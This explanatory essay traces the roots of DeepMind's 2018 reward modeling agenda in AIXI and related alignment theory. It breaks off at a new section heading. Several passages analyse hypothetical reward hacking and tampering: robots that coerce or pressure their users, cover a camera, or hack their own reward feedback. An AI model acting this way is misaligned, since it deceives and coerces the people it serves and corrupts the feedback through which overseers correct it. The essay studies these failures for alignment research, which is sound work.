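# Theoretical roots of DeepMind's 2018 agenda for scalable agent alignment via reward modeling

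## The 2018 agenda and the theory of universal agents

In November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues, mostly at the London AI company DeepMind, published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda for building artificial agents that behave as their users intend. Its central idea is to learn from a person's feedback how that person would score an agent's behavior, and then to train an agent to score well. Jan Leike and two of his five co-authors, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, had earlier worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on the theory of universal agents. These are idealized learners that can in theory cope with any environment a computer program could produce, but no real computer could run them. Some of the agenda's ideas come from that theory, and others from the practice of training neural networks. The two sources are easy to confuse because some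 of the same people worked on both.

### Reinforcement learning

Both lines of work use reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step, the agent takes an action in its environment and receives an observation, such as a camera image or the pixels of a game screen, and a number called the reward. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history. A policy is a rule that maps a history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward over time, with distant rewards usually counting for less. Rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent has to work out which actions were responsible, such as which moves won a game of Go. This is called the credit assignment problem. The agent also has to choose between collecting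 the rewards it knows about and exploring for better ones. Leike pointed out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that exploration can lead into traps the agent cannot escape.

Most practical work assumes for simplicity that the next observation depends only on the current one and the action taken, so the agent can ignore the rest of its history. Such an environment is called a Markov decision process. One of Leike's examples of success is DeepMind's deep Q-network, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. The score in a video game serves as the reward, but a task like answering somebody's email has no built-in reward.

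### What the agenda proposes

The agenda starts from that missing reward. People who want help with ordering food, writing software or running a business usually know what they want but can't write it down as a formula. The proposed solution, reward modeling, separates what to achieve from how to achieve it, as Leike and colleagues describe it. The user gives feedback on the agent's behavior, for instance by saying which of two stretches of behavior was better. From this feedback, a reward model learns to predict how the user would score behavior, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trains on the predicted scores. Both processes run at the same time, so the user can keep correcting the reward model as the agent changes.

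The separation has practical advantages. The user doesn't have to judge every step the agent takes, which matters because an agent can need weeks of playing time to learn one Atari game. The user also doesn't have to know how to do the task, since the agent handles credit assignment. Engineers can switch to a more capable learning algorithm when one becomes available. When something goes wrong, they can ask whether the reward model specifies the wrong goal or the policy is bad at pursuing the right one.

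The proposal depends on two assumptions. The first is that machines can learn what users intend accurately enough, and the second is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. In support of the first, Leike and colleagues observe that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning has coped with fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They concede that neural networks fail on inputs crafted to fool them and on inputs unlike their training data, but hold that these failures do not contradict the assumption. This defense is weaker than it seems, because training can reward the agent for finding just such inputs, a danger they later describe.

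The assumption about evaluation also has exceptions. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, although checking is usually easier when an explanation is required too. The assumption matters most in the recursive version of the scheme, where trained agents help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. Support for the two assumptions comes from everyday observation, image classification and an analogy with computational complexity theory, not from the theory of universal agents.

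Leike and colleagues then list five challenges that could stop reward modeling from working on harder tasks:

- *Amount of feedback.* With unlimited data of the right kind even a lookup table could store the correct rewards, so what matters is whether users can afford to supply enough.
- *Feedback distribution.* A reward model learns from situations that have come up, and has to be accurate about ones that have not.
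- *Reward hacking.* The agent gets more reward than the user intended through loopholes in how the reward is determined. It may exploit errors in the reward function itself (reward gaming) or interfere with the process that computes the reward (reward tampering).
- *Unacceptable outcomes.* Researchers can restart a simulation, but a personal assistant cannot unsend an email. The agent has to learn about some mistakes without making them.
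- *Reward-result gap.* Even with a correct reward model, the trained agent may behave as if it were optimizing something else.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposes ten approaches to these challenges: online feedback, off-policy feedback, leveraging existing data, hierarchical feedback, natural language, model-based reinforcement learning, side-constraints, adversarial training, uncertainty estimates and inductive bias. It also discusses how to establish trust in the resulting agents through design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees.

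The agenda is limited to one agent and one user, and it leaves aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them. Leike and colleagues present it as a list of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can scale, and they warn readers against taking it for a plan that would produce aligned agents if carried out.

### AIXI, step by step

The theory of universal agents concerns what behavior is optimal, practicality aside, if one assumes as little as possible about the environment (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter 2017, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). Hutter's answer is an agent called AIXI. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter 2005) constructs it by combining Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s for predicting any sequence that has a computable probability distribution with sequential decision theory, which deals with choosing actions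 over time. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, explained that Solomonoff's predictor is passive because its predictions do not affect what happens next, just as forecasting a planet's position does not move the planet. AIXI extends the method to cases where the agent's actions do affect what happens next, as a player's moves do in chess.

In cycle *k*, the agent takes an action *a<sub>k</sub>* and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation *o<sub>k</sub>* and a reward *r<sub>k</sub>*. The reward can be sparse, such as +1 for winning a chess game, −1 for losing it and 0 at all other times. The definition doesn't specify where the reward comes from or who decided on it. AIXI predicts the reward like any other output of the environment, but also acts to make it large. Much of the later work on agents that interfere with their own rewards builds on this treatment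 of reward.

The agent also needs beliefs about which environment it is in. AIXI starts with all computable environments, each represented by a program *q* that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, so each additional bit halves the weight, and simpler environments count for more. AIXI learns by discarding programs whose output disagrees with what has happened so far.

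That leaves the choice of action. If only one step remained, the calculation would be the one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* starts from: for each action, multiply every possible reward by its probability, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total. With more steps to come, the total also has to include the rewards expected later, and those depend on what the agent will do later. So the calculation alternates between averaging over what the environment might do and picking the best response to it, much as a chess program alternates between the two players' moves. For an agent with a lifetime of *m* cycles, Hutter fits all of this into one line:

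$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of every program *q* that would print exactly the percepts *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> to *o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>* in response to the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>m</sub>*, and this total measures how plausible that course of events is. The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life if events take that course. To the left of the bracket, each sum averages over the percepts that might come in a cycle, and each max represents the agent choosing its best action at that later point. The arg max at the front returns the action to take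 now.

A toy case shows how AIXI weighs a program's length against the reward it predicts. Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs fit its history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The short program then has eight times the weight of the long one. The short program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The long program predicts 0 for the left and 5 for the right. Left scores 8 × 1 = 8 and right scores 1 × 5 = 5, so AIXI presses left. If the long program predicted 10 for the right button, AIXI would press right, even though it assigns that program a much lower probability.

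Aslanides and colleagues write the same agent in the language of Bayesian statistics, which is the form that much of the later safety work uses. Here an environment ν gives a probability ν(*e*) to each percept *e*, and the agent predicts with a weighted mixture of all the environments under consideration:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

*K*(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. After each percept, the agent multiplies every weight *w*<sub>ν</sub> by ν(*e*)/ξ(*e*), so environments that predicted the percept well gain weight and the rest lose it. The weights and probabilities depend on the complete history. AIXI makes no Markov assumption and does not assume that it can see the full state of the world.

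Hutter acknowledged that AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can run it. He constructed a cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, that outperforms any other agent with the same limits on time and space, but the computing time it needs grows exponentially with the space limit. Leike later proved the stronger result that even a program allowed to revise its answer any finite number of times before settling cannot always arrive at AIXI's exact choice, although such programs can come arbitrarily close to optimal.

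### Who came from where

Hutter hired Legg in 2003 to do a PhD on AIXI, according to Hutter's *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page*. Legg did the research at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, and defended the thesis at the University of Lugano on 17 June 2008. The university's notice of the defense, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists Hutter as research advisor. In the preface to the thesis, Legg takes credit for the classification of environments in which universal agents learn to behave optimally and for the particular formula for measuring machine intelligence, but the chapters on both draw on papers that the two wrote together. Another chapter, on estimating future rewards, started from Hutter's handwritten, unpublished derivations, which Legg checked, extended and tested.

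Leike's thesis followed in November 2016 at the Australian National University (ANU). Leike thanks Hutter as supervisor and as the inventor of the theory on which the thesis depends, and names Everitt among fellow students. The thesis is nonetheless critical of that theory. Legg had counted AIXI's Pareto optimality among the strongest known results for a completely general agent. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not set AIXI apart.

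Everitt also wrote a thesis at ANU, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, which Leike and colleagues date to 2018 and the library record dates to 2019 (Everitt, 2019). The record lists no supervisor, so the evidence for Hutter's part comes from joint papers. One, on the alignment problem for AIXI-type agents, was under submission when the agenda cited it. Another, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), surveys the whole field. All three listed ANU as their affiliation on it in May 2018, six months before the agenda appeared. An earlier Lifeboat Foundation profile, *Tom Everitt, MSc*, gives Everitt's specialty as AI safety and lists papers on death and suicide in universal AI and on wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal.

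The other three authors had different backgrounds. David Krueger, from the Montreal machine learning institute Mila, worked on the agenda as an intern at DeepMind. Krueger and Leike had written a 2016 workshop paper on agents that are penalized for observing their rewards. Miljan Martic had worked on DeepMind's experiments in learning from human preferences and on its test environments for AI safety. Vishal Maini had co-written a DeepMind essay that sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. None of the three appears in the agenda's reference list as a co-author of Hutter's, and Hutter joined DeepMind only in 2019, according to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*.

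By 2018, Legg and Leike had both worked on theory and experiments, so the agenda's authors can't be neatly divided into theorists and experimenters. An idea from either man could have come from either kind of work. ML Anthology's publication list *Legg, Shane* includes work on universal prediction from 2006, a paper with Hutter from 2007, and experiments from 2017 and 2018 in which neural networks learned from human preferences. Leike co-authored those experiments.

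### The authors' own view of the theory

Leike and colleagues explain how they think foundational theory is useful when they discuss a different agenda, proposed by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. That agenda covers the mathematics of idealized agents, including agents that are part of the environment they reason about. Leike and colleagues grant that such tools might one day be necessary, for example to verify an agent that designs its own successor. But they report that some of the questions proved quite difficult, and argue that even complete answers would leave a gap between the theory and the alignment of real agents. For now, they regard the answers less as direct solutions than as "intuition pumps", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for thought experiments that guide the reader's intuition.

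The remark concerns Soares and Fallenstein's questions, and calling it a verdict on AIXI would be a stretch. Still, it covers some work by the agenda's own authors, since its examples of progress include a 2016 paper by Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein as well as Everitt's thesis. The agenda also departs from this assessment elsewhere, citing the same thesis for "principled solutions" to reward tampering, which are much more than an intuition pump.

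*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also calls for theory about deep neural networks. It describes a "dire lack" of guarantees for them, such as bounds on how much data an algorithm needs before it is probably close to correct. Theorems about AIXI cannot provide these guarantees, because they describe an agent with unlimited computation and no network to train.

The agenda's modest estimate of the theory is close to what Legg, one of its co-authors, had thought ten years earlier. In 2008 he wrote that attempts to turn the theory into working methods had produced mere shadows of it, and that its main use so far was as a tool for studying the properties of superintelligent machines. Hutter has been more optimistic. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he reported that impressive applications had finally quieted the complaint that universal AI was only a theory.

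### Three tests of inheritance

Shared authorship is weak evidence that the agenda inherited an idea from earlier work, because people change fields and cite their old papers out of habit or courtesy. A claim of inheritance should pass three tests: Leike and colleagues cite the earlier work, they use the same definition and not just a similar word, and their conclusion depends on the earlier result being true.

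The 2018 agenda cites Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) when it calls for alignment methods that keep working for agents with superhuman performance across a wide variety of domains. *Universal Intelligence* takes informal definitions of intelligence from experts, extracts what they have in common and expresses it mathematically. Roughly, it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agenda echoes this informal idea but never uses the mathematical measure, so it borrows the definition at most partly. Its case for methods that scale doesn't depend on the measure either, and would be just as good if the measure were badly flawed. The clearest link is therefore the citation, which is easier to find than a shared definition or a dependent argument but is weaker evidence of a theoretical root.

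The vocabulary shifted between papers, so each paper's definitions need separate checking. In a footnote, Leike and colleagues treat reward hacking as another name for reward corruption, the term Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Legg used in 2017. But reward corruption covers any mismatch between the reward the user intends and the reward the agent receives, including one caused by a faulty sensor that the agent did nothing to exploit. Reward hacking is narrower, so a theorem about reward corruption may or may not be useful for understanding it.

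The dependence test is the demanding one, and whether a result passes has nothing to do with how famous it is or who wrote it. Orseau did not co-write the agenda, but the agenda can still depend on one of Orseau's results.

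## How the agenda describes the agent, its environment and its user

The second section of the agenda briefly states the problem of aligning an agent. The agent takes actions and receives observations as usual, but it receives no reward. In a footnote, Leike and colleagues specify the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process without a reward function.

In a "partially observable" environment, the agent cannot see the underlying state directly. A kitchen robot can't see into a closed cupboard, so its current camera image doesn't show where the cups are, but an image from ten minutes ago might. The policy therefore takes the whole history as its input. AIXI also acts on the whole history, but that isn't evidence that the idea came from AIXI. Using the history is the usual way to handle hidden states, and Leike and colleagues cite a standard textbook for this setup, not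 Hutter's work on AIXI.

Unusually, the environment has no reward function. Instead, a user communicates with the agent through an "interaction protocol" that Leike and colleagues deliberately leave open. The user might demonstrate the task, score the agent's behavior, compare two stretches of it or write down an explicit objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the user supplies a reward function. A solution is a policy whose behavior accords with the user's intentions, so it depends on the user as well as the environment. Two people with identical kitchens need different policies if one wants the pans scrubbed and the other wants them left to soak. For AIXI, by contrast, the environment determines what is best because it produces the rewards.

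This definition covers almost any way of instructing a machine, but it doesn't represent the user's intentions mathematically, so nobody could prove from it alone that a given policy is a solution. The earlier formal treatments that Leike and colleagues cite each represent those intentions with a different mathematical object.

### Dewey's value learner

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes AIXI's reward as part of each percept and says it can depend on everything that has happened so far. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as uncertain about both the reward function and how the environment works. AIXI sees the reward at every step and always aims to make the total large, so it has to learn which actions bring more reward, not what somebody wants.

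Daniel Dewey objected to this in *Learning What to Value* (2011), published in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*. Dewey, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued that a reinforcement learner serves human goals only as long as its designers can make reward depend on them. A more capable agent is better at serving those goals, but also better at getting the reward in other ways.

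The first repair is to replace the sum of rewards with a utility function *U* that scores the agent's complete history, an idea Dewey took from earlier work by Nick Hay. That requires somebody to write *U* down in advance. So Dewey's second repair gives the agent a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for judging, from the history, how probable it is that each is the right one:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\, yx_{k+1:m}} P_1(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k) \sum_U U(yx_{\le m})\, P_2(U \mid yx_{\le m})$$

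Here *y* stands for actions, *x* for observations and *m* for the length of the agent's life. *P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of each complete history, given the past and the action under consideration. The inner sum is the average of that history's scores under every candidate *U*, weighted by *P*<sub>2</sub>, and the formula contains no reward term.

Suppose a robot has to serve a drink and has two candidate reward functions. One gives 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and the other gives the reverse. The robot assigns 60% probability to the tea function, so serving tea straight away has an expected reward of 0.6. Asking first lowers the reward by 0.1 under either function, but the answer reveals which function is right, so the robot can then serve the right drink for a reward of 0.9. It therefore asks first, even though neither function rewards asking.

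The agent's choices now depend on what *P*<sub>2</sub> counts as evidence about the user's goals. In a footnote, Dewey maintains that the agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of a convenient goal as long as *P* obeys the axioms of probability. But the probabilities must also come from a model in which the agent's actions can reveal what the user wants but can't change it. Suppose the tea is stale and worth only 0.5 even to a tea drinker, and *P*<sub>2</sub> treats any spoken request for coffee as proof that the user wants coffee. The robot then does best by pressuring the user into saying "coffee", which is worth 0.9, while an honest question is worth only 0.6. If *P*<sub>2</sub> instead treats an answer given under pressure as uninformative, the robot still assigns a 60% probability to tea, and pressuring the user is worth at most 0.3, less than an honest question. Armstrong (2015),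 in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when agents that learn values have this kind of incentive to steer their own learning, and constructed an "indifferent" agent that lacks it.

Dewey's "value learner" learns less than its name suggests. The inner sum is a function of the complete history, so the agent maximizes one fixed, composite utility function that the designer wrote. New evidence changes which histories score well under that function, but doesn't change the function.

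Leike and colleagues call Dewey's paper the first formal treatment of the alignment problem but don't explain why. They contrast it with science fiction, philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, and informal technical writing that goes back to Norbert Wiener in 1960. Dewey's formula is more precise than any of these, and it separates what the user wants from every signal the agent receives. But the paper is first only in a narrow sense. Hibbard, who used the same kind of mathematics to study unintended AI behavior, counts two other papers at the 2011 conference, both by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, that analyzed how agents might fail their designers' intentions. One of them also gives its agents a utility function over histories. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior, is about a decade older. Among these, only Dewey's agent treats its own goal as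 unknown and weighs evidence about it while acting, so "first" is fair if Leike and colleagues meant that problem.

### Three ways to supply a reward

The agenda keeps the reward signals that Dewey gave up. The closest earlier model of how it uses them is in a technical report from June 2018, five months before the agenda. In that report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) compare three setups for reinforcement learning. They replaced it with a different paper in 2019, but the agenda cites the 2018 report.

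With a *preprogrammed reward function*, a designer writes the function before the agent starts, and nobody corrects its mistakes afterwards. Everitt and Hutter cite an agent trained on the video game Road Runner that preferred getting killed at the end of the first level to playing the harder second one.

With a *human as the reward function*, a person watches the agent and rewards it, for instance with a thumbs-up button. The person can respond to things no designer foresaw, but the agent can also manipulate the person. In one of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, a household robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward falls below the maximum. For an agent that maximizes the reward signal, any history with full reward at every step is optimal, however the agent obtained it. They conclude that this setup offers more problems than solutions.

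The remaining setup, *interactive learning of a reward function*, puts a learned component, which Everitt and Hutter call a reward predictor, between the human and the agent. The human supplies data, such as demonstrations or statements of preference, and the predictor keeps learning from them how to turn the agent's observations into rewards. If the data are plain numbers that the predictor passes on unchanged, the human is again the reward function. The extra component lets the agent plan with an explicit reward function that the human can still correct. If the agent finds a way to feed the predictor camera images that make a bad situation look good, the human can supply data showing that the situation is bad, which lowers the predicted reward.

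The agenda's first figure shows nearly the same arrangement as Everitt and Hutter's diagram, with the reward model in place of the reward predictor. It is meant to show how the system should work, whereas Everitt and Hutter mark the agent's possible unintended influences in red. They also include a node for the human's true utility function, which no part of the machine can read.

The influence ran at least partly from experiments with reward models to the theory of universal agents, although Hutter's co-authorship of the earlier paper might suggest the reverse. Everitt and Hutter list learning from human preferences, which Leike, Martic, Legg and others tested in 2017, as one of the systems their setup describes. The neural-network system was already working when they drew a causal diagram that included it. They also saw a weakness that the experiments were too small to show. An agent that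 improves itself would probably raise its own intelligence but not the predictor's, so it could become far better at reasoning than the predictor that evaluates it.

### What misalignment can cost

Everitt and Hutter also give a definition of misalignment, which the agenda lacks. Let *u*<sub>true</sub> be the utility of events to the human and *u*<sub>agent</sub> the utility function that the agent maximizes. The human cares about the actual state of the world, while the agent has only its history, so they first average the true utility over the states of the world that are compatible with each history. Misalignment is the expected size of the gap between the two functions, given how the agent in fact behaves. In simplified notation, their result is:

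$$\underbrace{E[u_{\text{true}}]}_{\text{true value}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{E[u_{\text{agent}}]}_{\text{agent's own expected utility}} \;-\; \underbrace{E\big[\,|u_{\text{agent}} - u_{\text{true}}|\,\big]}_{\text{misalignment}}$$

The proof is that the two expected utilities differ by the average of *u*<sub>agent</sub> − *u*<sub>true</sub>, which cannot exceed the average absolute difference between the two functions. Everitt and Hutter rescale both functions to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so that the result doesn't depend on the units. They must take these averages over some reference mix of behavior, because averaging under the agent's own policy would make both expected utilities zero.

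For example, a cleaning robot might have a utility of +1 if its camera shows a clean room at the end of the day and −1 if not, while its owner has a utility of +1 if the room really is clean and −1 if not. There are four possible outcomes, and both functions satisfy the rescaling if the reference mix counts them equally. The robot's record of its own actions is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The table compares three robots with these two utility functions.

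| Robot | What happens | Own expected utility | Misalignment | Lower bound on true value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% cleans the room, 10% covers the camera | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cunning | 10% cleans the room, 90% covers the camera | 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Clumsy | Always cleans, but half the time smears the lens and sees dirt | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The ordinary and the cunning robot do equally well by their own standard, but the ordinary one is useful and the cunning one is harmful. Misalignment in this sense therefore depends on both the reward function and the situations the agent brings about, and it can grow as the agent gets better at finding loopholes. The clumsy robot shows how loose the bound can be, since it is bad at its own goal and considerably misaligned, but its owner still gets a clean room every day. Everitt and Hutter think that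 most present-day AI systems are similar, and are useful partly because they aren't capable enough to pursue a faulty goal to its extreme.

They expect true value to fall rapidly with misalignment in highly intelligent agents. The inequality doesn't prove this, because it only bounds how bad things can get. It also isn't specific to universal agents, since the proof would work for any agent and any two utility functions. Leike and colleagues make the same point in words, writing that different levels of performance "tolerate different degrees of misalignment". They neither state nor need the inequality, so it fails the dependence test.

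### The existence proof

Leike and colleagues hope that reward modeling can handle all specification problems, the safety problems that arise because the agent's incentives differ from what the user intends. They support this with what they call a simple existence proof. Let *H* be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If *H* is not empty, they argue, there is a reward function *r* for which every optimal policy produces behavior from *H* with probability 1. Their example is an *r* that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in *H*.

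A reward like this has to depend on the history. Suppose the user wants the robot to ask before it throws food away. Once the fridge is empty, the kitchen looks the same whether or not the robot asked, so a reward based only on the current camera image would be the same in both cases. AIXI's rewards and Dewey's utility functions can both depend on the history, and this is where the agenda comes closest to relying on the theory of universal agents. It still doesn't strictly need that theory, because adding a record of the past to the environment's state would have the same effect.

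The argument has a gap because its conclusion requires a policy that achieves good behavior with certainty, and a nonempty *H* shows only that good behavior is possible. For example, if a robot carrying plates has a 1% chance of slipping whatever it does, and a broken plate puts a history outside *H*, then *H* contains many histories but no policy stays inside it with probability 1. The argument works if such a policy is assumed to exist. That policy collects every available reward, and any policy that risks leaving *H* permanently collects less on average, so it cannot be optimal.

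An optimal policy also has to exist, which isn't guaranteed. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a counterexample in which the agent earns a single reward, of 1 − 1/*t*, when it first takes a certain action at time *t*. Waiting one step longer always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. The paper shows that this can't happen if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make almost no difference to the total. The agenda's *r* meets that condition with the usual discounting of later rewards, and the counterexample is a problem only for goals that don't penalize delay.

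The proof does not show how to learn *r*. Knowing *r* means knowing exactly which histories are in *H*, and the agenda exists because users cannot write that down. With only two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are about 1.1 trillion histories of 20 steps. If a user labels a thousand of them, those labels help with the rest only if the reward model generalizes correctly. Leike and colleagues say that the model must have enough capacity to represent *r* and be able to learn it from a reasonable amount of data, and that the trained agent must end up close enough to *H*. Their proof removes only the worry that some kinds of intended behavior might be impossible to express as a reward.

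Even this holds only for *r* as a mathematical function. If a robot rewires its own reward counter, its behavior is outside *H* and *r* assigns it no reward, but the counter still goes up, so a machine trained on the counter would learn to rewire it. This was the core of Dewey's case against reinforcement learning, which Dewey concluded was "not appropriate" for artificial general intelligence in the real world. Leike and colleagues credit Dewey with formalizing the problem but adopt the method Dewey rejected. Their definition of the problem does not address this objection, so any answer must come from their proposals against reward tampering.

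### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The agenda also credits a refinement of the problem that came from outside the theory of universal agents. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) was written at the University of California, Berkeley, and cites neither Hutter nor Dewey. It starts from two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopts the reward function it infers from a person's morning behavior would try to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who silently makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than one who shows it where the spare beans are.

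"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Both players know the probability distribution from which θ is drawn, but only the human knows the value of θ. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn about θ, and the human has a reason to teach the robot.

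In their example, θ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a paperclip, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth 1. But the robot would then conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. For any θ, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, it is better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92. Between those limits, the best demonstration is usually not what an expert working alone would do.

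Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies requires the robot to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than general cooperative games with hidden information. They also simulated a robot that learned to navigate a grid from demonstrations. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, it did better with demonstrations designed to teach than with expert ones.

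Leike and colleagues treat this game as a formal model of reward modeling and raise two objections. One is that it replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior, the probabilities the players start from. The other is that nobody can prescribe how a user should behave. If the user could observe θ, the efficient solution would be to transmit it to the robot and run ordinary reinforcement learning. But people don't have that kind of access to their own preferences, and they may find it easier to show what they want by choosing.

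The second objection is sound, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded part of it when they called it "clearly infeasible" to program both players with a coordinated policy. But they did not question the assumption that the human knows θ, which is the larger problem.

The objection about priors also applies to Dewey's pool of utility functions, and to some extent to the agenda itself. A neural network trained on limited feedback has to favor some reward functions over others that fit the same data. Leike and colleagues call this tendency inductive bias and say the reward model may need the right one. Reward modeling therefore also has something like a prior, but it is implicit and hard to inspect.

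### What the agenda left out

Dewey's agent, AIXI and the Berkeley robot all start from explicit probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The agenda requires neither step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once the robot has no more chances to learn, its best policy is to maximize the average of the reward functions it considers possible. A single reward model that predicts this average would do just as well at that point, so the loss comes earlier, while the robot can still learn. The tea-serving robot asked its question because it kept two possibilities separate. An agent that receives only their average, 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee, has no reason to ask and serves tea. Leike and colleagues try to recover some of this ability to ask by giving the reward model estimates of its own uncertainty, which the training process could use to decide when to request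 feedback. This is one of ten approaches they list and is not part of their definition of the problem.

Wyeth and Hutter have extended the theory of universal agents in the direction Dewey proposed. They replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories and allow environments that produce no rewards. They believe they are the first to do this rigorously, and one of their reasons for doing it is that alignment may require a utility function that users can specify. Their theory also covers Dewey's value learner if the composite function of history that it maximizes is continuous. It doesn't address how to obtain the utility function, which is the problem the agenda concentrates on.

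Their theory also has to deal with a complication that Dewey set aside by replacing AIXI's prior with an unspecified "appropriate distribution" over histories. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, so the probabilities of what comes next can add up to less than 1. Designers can treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying or as ignorance about what follows. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If the end is death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it is ignorance, and the agent assumes it will then receive the worst possible reward, which is 1 per step, always taking the risk is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy. So even with a fully specified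 utility function, the agent's choice can depend on how its designers interpret the missing probability.

The agenda's definition of the problem also leaves out the agent's place in the world. Dewey insisted on discussing "agent implementations", physical machines that their surroundings can damage or alter. AIXI plans as if it will always go on maximizing reward, whereas Dewey's agent must predict its own future decisions like any other event. In Everitt and Hutter's model, the state of the world and the agent's own actions can change the policy it follows at each timestep. Some recent theory also studies agents inside their environments. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concerns learning among several agents.

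In the agenda's formal setup, by contrast, the agent, the user and the reward model are all outside the environment, and the agent affects the environment only through its actions. This makes the problem simpler to state, but the setup can't describe an agent that changes its own reward model, because the environment's state doesn't include the reward model. Leike and colleagues discuss that danger at length as reward tampering. To express it mathematically, they would need the kind of model that Dewey or Everitt and Hutter used.

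## The delusion box: an agent that controls its own inputs

In 2005, Hutter raised the possibility that an agent might interfere with its own reward, in a short passage of *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (pp. 238-239). Hutter's article *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains nearly the same words. Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent may manipulate or threaten the people who hand out its rewards to get more, and that this is a problem with any intelligence superior to humans, not only AIXI. Where there are no people to manipulate, for instance because the rewards serve the agent's survival, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback".

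*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites Hutter (p. 239) for the term "reward hacking". The citation could mislead, because Hutter went on to predict that AIXI would probably resist hacking its reward. He reasoned that doing so is unlikely to improve its long-term survival, and that most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

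The weak point in this reasoning is that AIXI maximizes reward, so survival matters to it only as a way of collecting more. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step for 100 steps, for a total of 50. Hacking earns 1 per step, but an agent that neglects its upkeep breaks down sooner. If it lasts 40 steps, hacking earns only 40 and AIXI resists. If it lasts 60, hacking earns 60 and AIXI hacks. AIXI will therefore hack even if hacking shortens its life, as long as it survives long enough to collect more reward than honest work would earn. A capable agent could also hack its reward and still keep its batteries charged.

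### Splitting the environment in two

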